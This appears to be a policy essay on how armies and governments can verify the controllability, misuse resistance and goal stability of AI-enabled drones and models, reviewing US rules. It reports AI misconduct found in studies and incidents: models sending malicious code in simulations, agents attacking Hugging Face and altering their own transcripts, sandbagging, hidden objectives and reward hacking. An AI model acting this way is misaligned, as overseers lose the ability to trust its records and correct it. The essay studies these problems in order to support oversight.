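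The researchers then put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, while Anthropic's later Opus 5.5 never did. Opus 5.5 may be better aligned, but Anthropic's later models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned such a test in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell whether better alignment or greater suspicion lowered the scores. Astra's score is also hard to interpret because it stated in 89 percent of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

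Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model says its surroundings are simulated.

### Drills and near misses

An army can rehearse losing control of a drone. Without warning the crew, an officer cuts the drone's radio link or orders it to stop, then records whether it stopped, how long that took and who noticed. This tests how well the drone and its crew can be controlled together. People can be slow to act even after an alert, as OpenAI's staff were in stopping a training run in September. A drone flying at 30 metres a second travels 1.8 kilometres during each minute of delay.

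Drills mislead when they are easier than a real emergency. Crews who know the date will be ready, and commanders may prefer to practise in good weather and on an empty range.

Near-miss reports record events that almost caused harm, such as a drone locking on to a friendly vehicle and then releasing the lock. These events are more common than disasters, so they give an earlier warning. Suppose one in 50 lock-ons to friendly vehicles ends in a strike. If crews report 20 of these lock-ons in 2,000 sorties, the army can estimate a rate of about two strikes in 10,000 sorties, probably before the first one happens. This estimate depends on the one-in-50 figure, which the army has to guess until it has seen some strikes.

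Crews could also report attempted hijackings and ignored commands, so their reports can provide evidence about all three hidden properties. The reports are useless if crews fear punishment for filing them or if nobody acts on them, as happened with the errors Patriot made in training.

Automatic logs do not depend on a crew's honesty, but they can be incomplete or false. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Charnock and colleagues report that about 10 percent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators reviewed, the agents had used techniques that made the record differ from their actions. An army should therefore keep its logs on equipment that the logged system cannot alter.

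### Blind audits of models with planted flaws

An army needs to know how often auditors miss flaws before it trusts a clean audit. In a blind audit, one group trains a model to have a particular flaw, and another group tries to find the flaw without knowing what it is. The second group's success rate shows how much to trust an audit that finds nothing. Most of these studies are relevant to goal stability, but a planted flaw can also represent sabotage by an enemy.

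Auditors do well when a model doesn't try to hide what it is doing. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own auditing methods in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an automated auditor identified three models trained to sabotage the company and cleared two harmless ones, but the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their behavior.

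In Anthropic's 2025 study, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues gave a model the objective of exploiting flaws in how it was rewarded and trained it to conceal this. Three of four blinded teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). One technique from the study makes the model write the user's side of a conversation, which can expose things it has learned to leave out of its own answers. The study did not include harmless models built to cause false alarms.

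*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a team could distinguish harmless models from models that were sandbagging, or hiding an ability during a test. Three or four people had 160 person-hours to classify five models, and they got only one right. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly accused all three harmless models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two right, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Training on a single correct answer restored the hidden ability in every sandbagger, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything.

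AuditBench tested an automated auditor on 56 models containing a total of 14 kinds of planted behaviour. One kind was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, which a NATO army would want to find in a planning model. The auditor included the right behaviour among its ten guesses in 35.5 percent of runs when it used ordinary conversation, and in 58 percent with the best tool. On the hardest group of models to audit, the average across all tools was 22.2 percent.

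Flaws that arise by accident may be easier or harder to find than planted ones. Anthropic had success detecting overt saboteurs in January, but in September, after investigating its models' security breaches, it said that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

### The model's internal states and training records

*Interpretability* means reading a model's internal states. Researchers record the activity inside a network while it processes a prompt, then use other software to estimate which concepts are active or whether the activity resembles deception. This could reveal a wrong goal before the model acts on it.

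Interpretability tools sometimes reveal a model's hidden properties. On one group of AuditBench models, the auditor found a hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs using conversation alone, and in 8 of 16 with a tool that translated internal activity into concepts. However, a tool that used only the model's text found it in 15 of 16. On the models trained most strongly not to confess, the auditor did slightly worse on average with interpretability tools than with no extra tool.

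Auditors can also miss what a tool shows them. One AuditBench model cheated on programming tests, and the tool picked out concepts about the format of programming problems, but the auditor didn't connect them to the cheating. Taylor and colleagues' deception detector correctly flagged a sandbagger but also raised false alarms on harmless models. An engineer who found that a drone's network responded strongly to heat would have good reason to test it on vehicles with cold engines, but not proof that it would strike an ambulance.

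Training records could also expose the same problem. If an inspector finds that 19,990 of 20,000 target images show warm engines, he can ask for more images of cold engines before anybody flies the drone. But this works only if someone recorded engine temperature or thinks to check it.

Records should include the versions of a model that its developer saved during training, because the finished model may no longer show behaviour that earlier versions did. Charnock and colleagues report that during one part of training, the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 mentioned being tested rose from 2 percent to over 20 percent. CNAS notes that cryptographic techniques can let outsiders verify a developer's claims about its training data. Doing this while protecting the developer's trade secrets is harder.

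### A safety case for a drone that must stop

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), engineers maintain it from the start of development until the system is retired. It can include evidence from all the methods above, and a good one also shows what remains unproved.

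Suppose an army requires its strike drone to break off an attack when told to, even after losing its main radio link. A drone cannot hear an order over a dead link, so the builder adds a backup receiver and a timer. The claim might read:

*If the main link fails during an attack, the drone disarms its warhead and cuts its motor within 5 seconds of a stop order on the backup link, or after 20 seconds of silence on both links. It fails to do so at most once in 1,000 times.*

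*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) reproduces an established four-level engineering scale on which the boundary between levels 2 and 3 is one in 1,000.

The builder keeps the trained model out of the decision. A small separate circuit reads the receiver and the timer, and can disarm the warhead and cut the motor whatever the model is doing. The stop then fails only if at least one of four parts fails, so the overall chance of failure is no more than the sum of the four:

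0.0003 + 0.0002 + 0.0002 + 0.0003 = 0.001

| Sub-claim | Allowed failures | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The receiver detects the order or the silence | 3 in 10,000 | 10,000 clean tests, some under jamming, and attacks by an independent team | An enemy might imitate the army's signal so that the timer never runs out |
| The circuit acts whatever the model does | 2 in 10,000 | 15,000 clean bench tests and an inspection of its wiring and code | A later upgrade might let the model reset it |
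| The warhead disarms | 2 in 10,000 | 15,000 clean bench tests on inert warheads | Years of storage might weaken the mechanism |
| The motor cuts out | 3 in 10,000 | 10,000 clean bench tests | The falling drone might hit somebody |

The test counts come from the rule of three. At one every ten seconds, 15,000 bench tests take less than two days, while the same number of flights would take years. A few hundred flight drills are still needed to check that the parts work together. Four separate bounds at 95 percent guarantee only 80 percent confidence in the total, so a careful army would run more tests.

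The safety case does not establish whether the drone has chosen the right target. An enemy who jams both links can also stop every drone, and commanders who see the failed missions might be tempted to lengthen the timer from 20 seconds to 10 minutes. The drone could then fly 18 kilometres without control instead of 600 metres. Its hit rate would improve while its controllability got worse, as the strong claim predicts, and the old safety case would no longer apply.

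Safety cases can also fail because their writers look mainly for supporting evidence. Engineers try to correct for this with "defeaters", specific reasons a claim might be false, which the writers then have to answer.

### Gaming the new measures

If the army starts paying for successful stop drills, the drills become part of measured performance, *m*, and can draw effort away from safety properties they don't test. Tests of AI models have the same weakness. After its models' breaches, Anthropic added a test in which a hacking exercise has no permitted solution. The test is sensible, but if the company later trained its models on similar exercises, a pass would be weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

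Penalising visible signs of misalignment can make it harder to detect without removing it. The AuditBench researchers trained models not to admit to their planted behaviours. The models then confessed far less often, but they still showed the behaviours more strongly than the original model did. Training that explicitly penalised confessions produced the models that were hardest to audit.

A developer can accidentally teach a model to write reasoning that looks good by letting that reasoning influence the model's reward. This makes the reasoning less useful for finding bad intentions. Charnock and colleagues report that a technical error at Anthropic let a model's private reasoning influence its reward in 8 percent of training episodes.

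An army can reduce gaming by keeping some tests secret and changing them often. It can also use a model's written reasoning to diagnose problems without tying payments to it. But an army should not field a model whose reasoning reveals a plan to deceive its operators, so a builder who expects to lose the sale still has an incentive to hide that reasoning, just as it would to avoid a fine.

### The AI Now Institute's objection

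Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, argue that AI companies are replacing established safety engineering with weaker methods that use the same names. For example, companies use "safety cases" to set targets, when a safety case should show that a system meets a target somebody else has justified. In cybersecurity, "red-teaming" meant staging an attack to see how well an organisation detects and responds to it, but AI companies use the word for probing a model for harmful answers.

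Some researchers think general tests of AI models are a poor guide to military use. Aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and have no general test for every kind of vehicle. Similarly, a model's score on a set of puzzles does not show that it can safely help command a battle.

Their deeper complaint is that companies, citing a race with China, are deciding for themselves how much risk is acceptable. They argue that elected representatives and regulators should set that limit. If companies are setting it instead, race pressure lowers both the standard of evidence and the effort that builders put into meeting it.

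CNAS supports the reply that older methods do not fit learned systems, because engineers cannot trace these systems' behaviour through written rules. It is also hard to list the hazards of a model that can attempt almost any task. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that AI systems have an intractable number of ways to fail, but they conclude that many of these systems would be unsafe for military use by established principles, and that armed forces should not lower the standard to admit them.

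The drone's safety case supports part of each position. Traditional engineering was enough for the stop circuit because the builder had kept the trained model out of it. But traditional engineering cannot show that the model picks the right targets. For that, an army needs audits and training records, even if they are imperfect. Khlaaf and Myers West distinguish a system's intent from the hazards it creates, and they regard alignment tests as mostly about intent. If a drone has learned to strike warm objects, what it has learned is itself the hazard, so that distinction is hard to maintain.

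### What can be shown today

Controllability is the easiest of the three properties to demonstrate if the system has a simple way to stop and a separate device to enforce the stop. It is much harder to demonstrate for a language model that works through many other computers and whose users want it to push past obstacles.

Testers assessing a system's resistance to misuse can show that known attacks fail and report how much effort a skilled team needed to find a new one, but they cannot rule out further attacks.

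Goal stability is the hardest property to verify. One clear failure proves that a system lacks it, and varied tests can support it for a narrow task under specified conditions, but no method described here can establish it for a general model in war. Even a developer's own safety argument may be stronger for some harms than for others. Anthropic (2025) found strong reassurance that its Claude Opus 4 would not cause harm that requires long, reliable and covert effort, but less reassurance about harm from a single action. In a weapon, a single action can kill someone. The report also covered Opus 4.1 but not the later Sonnet 4.5, so a buyer who upgraded to Sonnet 4.5 would have needed a new argument.

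UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on interviews with 25 experts and a literature review, concludes that current oversight methods largely work well on today's systems but depend on features that may not last, such as models reasoning in text that people can read. It identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse. Developers do not routinely track many of the features that oversight depends on, so an army could lose a source of assurance without noticing.

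## Rules that require the evidence before fielding

An army may know how to test its drones for hidden properties and still skip the tests when it is in a hurry. A government can make skipping them harder by requiring the test evidence before a weapon enters service. To remain effective under competitive pressure, such a rule has to meet four conditions.

1. It names a hidden property. Otherwise testers tend to fall back on what they already measure.
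2. It demands evidence of that property, and does not accept a builder's word that the design provides it.
3. It lets an independent body stop fielding if the evidence is missing or bad. DOT&E reported in 2001 that the Predator had done badly in its tests, and the Air Force used it in Afghanistan anyway.
4. It survives a waiver, because officials are most likely to want one when a rival seems close.

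### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, tells the defence department, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies to adopt AI faster. It also tells them to ensure that this AI is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines the four terms.

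| Term | Definition in the memorandum | Closest property in the drone example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | "the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions" | Visible reliability |
| Robustness | The ability to keep up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions | Part of goal stability |
| Steerability | The ability to influence how a system works internally so that it pursues chosen objectives | Alignment, and so part of goal stability |
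| Controllability | The ability to watch what a system does and what results from it, and to correct it when necessary | Controllability |

Robustness and steerability together come close to goal stability, but a system could arguably have both and still pursue the wrong goal. The CoinRun agent could still run and jump when researchers moved the coin, so a tester who measured those skills would have called it robust. It was also steerable, since a small change to its training largely corrected its behavior. But it ran past the coin until somebody thought of making that change. A tester who counted the coins it collected would have found the fault, so whether testers find such faults depends heavily on what they count as performance.

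The definition of controllability is nearly the same as the one used here, but it sets no time limit. A crew that takes two hours to stop a drone would still count as taking corrective action.

None of the four terms covers resistance to misuse. The memorandum deals with it mainly under "AI security", which it defines as applying appropriate protection to keep AI systems confidential, intact and available. Because this definition describes an activity rather than a result, a programme could meet it by encrypting its drone's memory without finding out how long the encryption would delay an enemy engineer.

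The memorandum also requires "rigorous" testing, which the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes as a departure from earlier guidance. But the sentence on testing lists confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability. Reliability is the only one of the memorandum's four defined terms on that list. Agencies must design for the other three, robustness, steerability and controllability, and fund research on them. The drafters may not have meant the list to be complete, but an official short of time could test a drone's reliability and security, leave out the rest, and cite the text as justification.

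The memorandum sets no thresholds, such as the highest acceptable rate of ignored stop commands, and it does not appoint anyone to judge whether a particular system has passed or give anyone the power to refuse fielding. Some of this may appear in other documents. The defence secretary and the director of national intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard test methods for review, and a classified annex was due a month earlier.

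Nguyen, the National Security Agency's former chief responsible AI officer, reads the memorandum more generously. In his and Horowitz's pair of assessments, he lists independent evaluation among the things the government is building. But the memorandum assigns the test methods to the defence department and the intelligence agencies, which will also use the systems. It makes commanders and agency heads accountable for AI, and directs the same people to make new models available "without delay". Horowitz thinks human accountability is the right approach, but that it works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks.

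### Whose control the memorandum protects

Agencies must also ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". The quoted phrase might apply to all four actions or only to modification. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, a fact sheet on the memorandum, applies it to all four. On that reading, a drone's builder could keep a remote off switch that works only with the government's consent, whereas the narrower reading would bar the builder from having any off switch.

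The clause protects the government's control over its suppliers, which is different from an operator's control over a drone. Removing a builder's off switch can make a drone more resistant to misuse, because an enemy who broke into the builder's network could have used it. But removing the switch can also make the drone slower to correct. Suppose the builder discovers that its drone mistakes ambulances for military vehicles. It could ground the whole fleet within minutes if it had a switch, but otherwise it has to find an official with the authority to act. If that takes six hours and the army launches ten drones an hour, sixty more drones will take off in that time.

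An army could avoid most of this delay by keeping its own switch and an officer on duty to use it. Nguyen takes the memorandum to mean that a system must be "severable the moment it goes wrong", which implies such a switch. The definition of controllability does not mention a switch or specify who should monitor and correct the system.

It is also unclear whether the clause applies to behaviour a model learned in training. A company with no access to a delivered model may still have trained it to refuse certain tasks. The appeals court in the Anthropic case thought that such training could constrain military operations, so an agency might treat a trained refusal as a way to prevent use. If so, a supplier that trained its model to break off doubtful attacks could be in breach, even if the operators wanted that behaviour.

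No army can fully meet the part of the clause about adversaries. A supplier's contract does not bind an enemy, who can degrade most radio-controlled drones by jamming. Testers also cannot prove that no enemy is able to disable a system. Officials will therefore have to accept a weaker standard, and the memorandum contains no guidance on choosing one.

Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head may grant an exception for at most a year and must report it in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. The government limits these exceptions more tightly than waivers of the senior weapons reviews in Directive 3000.09, which have no such time limit.

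### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon can act alone while a person monitors it and can intervene.

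All of these weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, this standard does not require an operator to be in constant control, and it has no agreed definition. In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations called the vagueness deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. That is a fair point about war, but it leaves testers without a measurable standard. It is harder to fail a drone for allowing too little human judgment than for taking 30 seconds to obey a stop order when the limit is five.

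The directive's other duties are more concrete. They include rigorous testing, protection against tampering, legal review and the two senior reviews. Protection against tampering directly addresses resistance to misuse. Rigorous testing can provide evidence of goal stability, but only for the conditions that testers think to include.

The definitions also create a problem, because a weapon's category can depend on how an army uses it. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out an entire mission on their own. In a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said an operator still had to approve each attack. If an army dropped that step, the drone would become an autonomous weapon with no change to its hardware.

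Evidence from the earlier period could then mislead. Suppose a drone proposes 100 targets, four of them wrong, and its operators catch three of the four. The army records one wrongful strike per 100 proposed targets. Once the operators stop approving targets, the rate will rise to four per 100, although the drone hasn't changed. The directive's senior review might catch this if the reviewers ask for records of the rejected targets as well as the strikes.

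Even the limits on a semi-autonomous weapon can become unclear during a mission. The directive's examples of a specific target group include a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which aerial reconnaissance finds such a formation and a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it 20 minutes later, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The existing definition does not settle whether the drones may hunt for single tanks nearby or whether that would count as selecting new targets.

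*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the directive should also cover command software. A program that combines sensor data, picks targets and assigns drones to them can meet the directive's definition of selecting and engaging targets, but officials tend to apply that definition to the drone itself. If the department leaves such software out, the senior reviewers might examine every drone in a swarm but not the program that chooses its targets.

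The department expects AI to do more of this work. In April 2026 it approved new targeting doctrine without announcing it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, says the doctrine envisions systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, and that it warns the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

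NSPM-11 gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive, and ordered a review every year after that. By early December there seemed to be no report that he had issued the update, though the department could have done so quietly, as it did with the targeting doctrine. It is hard to predict whether a new version would be stricter, because it has to follow the memorandum's policy, which calls both for controllable systems and for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment.

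### What Congress has and has not required

Hegseth's monthly board cannot set aside a rule that Congress has written into statute. The defence act for 2026 requires only notice of waivers under Directive 3000.09, and the reviews themselves remain department policy.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 act, finished in June, would go much further. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the directive's review process into law and specify criteria for testing. A system would have to give operators adequate monitoring data and allow them to supervise it, intervene in or end its operation, and take manual control through fail-safe mechanisms. It would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

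Most of these requirements concern controllability, and they are specific enough for a tester to check. The text also keeps the phrase about appropriate judgment, which is too vague to check. The committee urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Republicans on the committee accepted language that largely follows a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

The requirement for records would be hard to meet in full. A drone with a neural network can store its sensor images and the score it gave each object, but engineers mostly cannot determine why the network gave those scores. A one-way attack drone also destroys its records when it explodes, unless it transmits them first, which it cannot do if the enemy is jamming its link. Even so, the images alone might show inspectors that every target the drone chose was warm.

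The committee also wants a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Its main advantage is that it would combine reports from many units. Suppose a drone has a fault that appears once in 10,000 sorties. A unit that flies 1,000 sorties has about a 10 percent chance of seeing it. Among thirty such units, there is about a 95 percent chance that at least one will see it. However, the repository would help find such a fault only after fielding, and only if crews recognise and report it.

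None of this was law in early December 2026. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports in its *Defense Readout* (2026) that the House passed its version of the act by 216 votes to 212 in July, while the Senate bill stalled after a procedural vote failed. Staff from the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise. On 2 December they were close to finishing, and party leaders were reportedly considering combining the act with a government funding bill, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*.

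If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and a new Congress has to start again. The rules on autonomous weapons might still survive, since Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee.

### Who would enforce the rules

The Senate text would make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". An adaptive adversary looks for weaknesses in a drone, so the clause would require evidence that the weapons resist misuse as well as perform well.

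In the same year, the department proposed cutting DOT&E's budget by about two thirds. The Arms Control Association mentions the proposal but doesn't give the department's reasons. The cut had not taken effect by mid-November, because Congress had extended 2026 funding levels until 11 December.

A smaller office would find fewer faults and do less to deter skimping, even among builders it never inspects. As an invented example, suppose DOT&E can closely examine three programmes in ten and detects skimped hidden work half the time when it is present. A builder that skimps then has a 15 percent chance of being caught, and a penalty of about seven times what it saved is enough to deter it. If the office can examine only one programme in ten, the chance falls to 5 percent and the penalty has to be twenty times the saving. The required penalty rises in proportion as inspections fall, so Congress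 could pass a strict rule and see little change in what builders do if too few programmes are inspected.

Some testing may move closer to the users. Section 917 of the Senate bill would authorise a new command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority to run operational tests, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Hegseth ordered work towards a similar command on 30 September, and a joint task force already handles operational testing, training and deployment together.

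Testers who work beside drone crews can learn quickly what goes wrong in the field, and they may design more realistic trials than a distant office would. But a commander who needs drones would also be in charge of the testers who might find them unfit. Nuclear weapons safety had this weakness until 1990, because the service that used a weapon also chaired the groups that reviewed it.

### The rules against the four tests

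| Rule | Names a hidden property | Demands evidence | Lets an independent body stop fielding | Survives a waiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSPM-11 | Yes, controllability, and the other two less directly | Partly, since it orders tests but sets no thresholds | No | Probably, though a president can rewrite it at any time |
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, protection against tampering | Yes, through testing and senior review | Partly, since the reviewers are outside the programme but answer to the secretary | The reviews do not, and the duty to test may not survive Hegseth's board |
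| Waiver notice in the 2026 act | No | No, only a reason for the waiver | No | Yes, for waivers under the directive |
| Senate committee text for the 2027 act (not law) | Yes, mainly controllability | Yes, with a role for DOT&E | Unclear | Yes against Hegseth's board, unless the final act allows waivers |

Every rule except the notice requirement names at least one hidden property, so American policy no longer overlooks these properties. No rule fully passes the third test. The Senate text comes closest, but it gives an office the duty to ensure that weapons work without the power to keep them out of service, so the office may end up writing reports that the services ignore.

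Goal stability gets the least protection. The closest provision is the Senate text's requirement that systems be robust enough to minimise failures. But the coin agent could have met requirements for human supervision, a stop button and full records while still having the wrong goal. A rule could address this more directly by requiring trials in which an independent team changes features the training images shared, such as warm engines or dry ground.

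A secretary who wants to move fast might object to the third test on constitutional grounds, since elected leaders and their appointees are supposed to decide when the country needs a weapon. This is a good argument against giving testers a permanent veto, but a weaker one against letting them stop fielding until the secretary personally overrules them in writing and tells Congress why. The secretary would still make the final decision, though it would be harder to make unnoticed.

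### Whether more proof means later weapons

CSIS states the main objection: "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture." It argues that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from every engagement, and that the United States cannot learn as fast by deliberating. It also says Russia has developed its V2U attack drone without the ethical and regulatory limits that Western countries observe. On this view, an American rule slows only the American army, whose soldiers later face an enemy with better weapons.

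The objection is a serious one, but the evidence for Russia's lead is uncertain. Elsewhere in the same paper, CSIS writes that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, though Russia has come closest. Reports that the V2U can find and attack targets on its own rely largely on Ukrainian intelligence. A country that fields such drones early will learn which ones miss, but for the reasons given earlier, it may not learn what an enemy has read from captured ones.

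Requiring evidence also delays a weapon only when the tests finish last. Suppose a factory needs six months to fill an order and testers need three months with early drones. If those drones arrive at the end of the fourth month, the tests finish at the end of the seventh and delay the weapon by one month, not three. When a parts shortage delayed the first orders from the Drone Dominance Program, testers could have attacked the memory and radio links of the drones already finished.

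Agencies can save more time by sharing results. In a September memo on counter-drone systems, Hegseth told approving officials to use existing documents when another service or agency has already cleared the same configuration or use, ExecutiveGov reports. This speeds up approval without discarding evidence if the first tests were good and the system has not changed. If the first tests missed a hidden flaw, every later approval that relies on them will repeat the mistake.

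CSIS also wants the army to have evidence. It wants the United States to try out autonomous systems in its own exercises and systematically analyze how they behave and where they fail after each mission. These exercises could reveal a good deal about controllability and something about goal stability, because crews would use the drones in many places and kinds of weather. They would reveal much less about capture and tampering unless an opposing team captured some of the drones and tried to tamper with them.

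Nguyen treats speed and safety as joint requirements, not as a choice. A program can meet both when the same engineering serves both, or when somebody pays for enough people to do both kinds of work. Otherwise, a manager who has to deliver a drone by June and also prove that its goals are stable will probably drop the proof.

When a safety property takes a long time to prove, an army can limit its approval to the uses that the evidence already supports. It could field the strike drone now with a person choosing every target, and keep autonomous targeting switched off until the trials are complete. Troops would get most of the drone's value immediately, except where jamming cuts the link to the operator, which is where they would most want autonomous targeting.

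Emergency approvals could also expire. NSPM-11 already limits exceptions for suppliers to a year, and the same limit on a fielding waiver would force officials to either produce the evidence or decide again. When the year ends, though, they may be unwilling to ground a weapon that troops have come to rely on. The Air Force, for example, kept flying the Predator despite its unencrypted video links.
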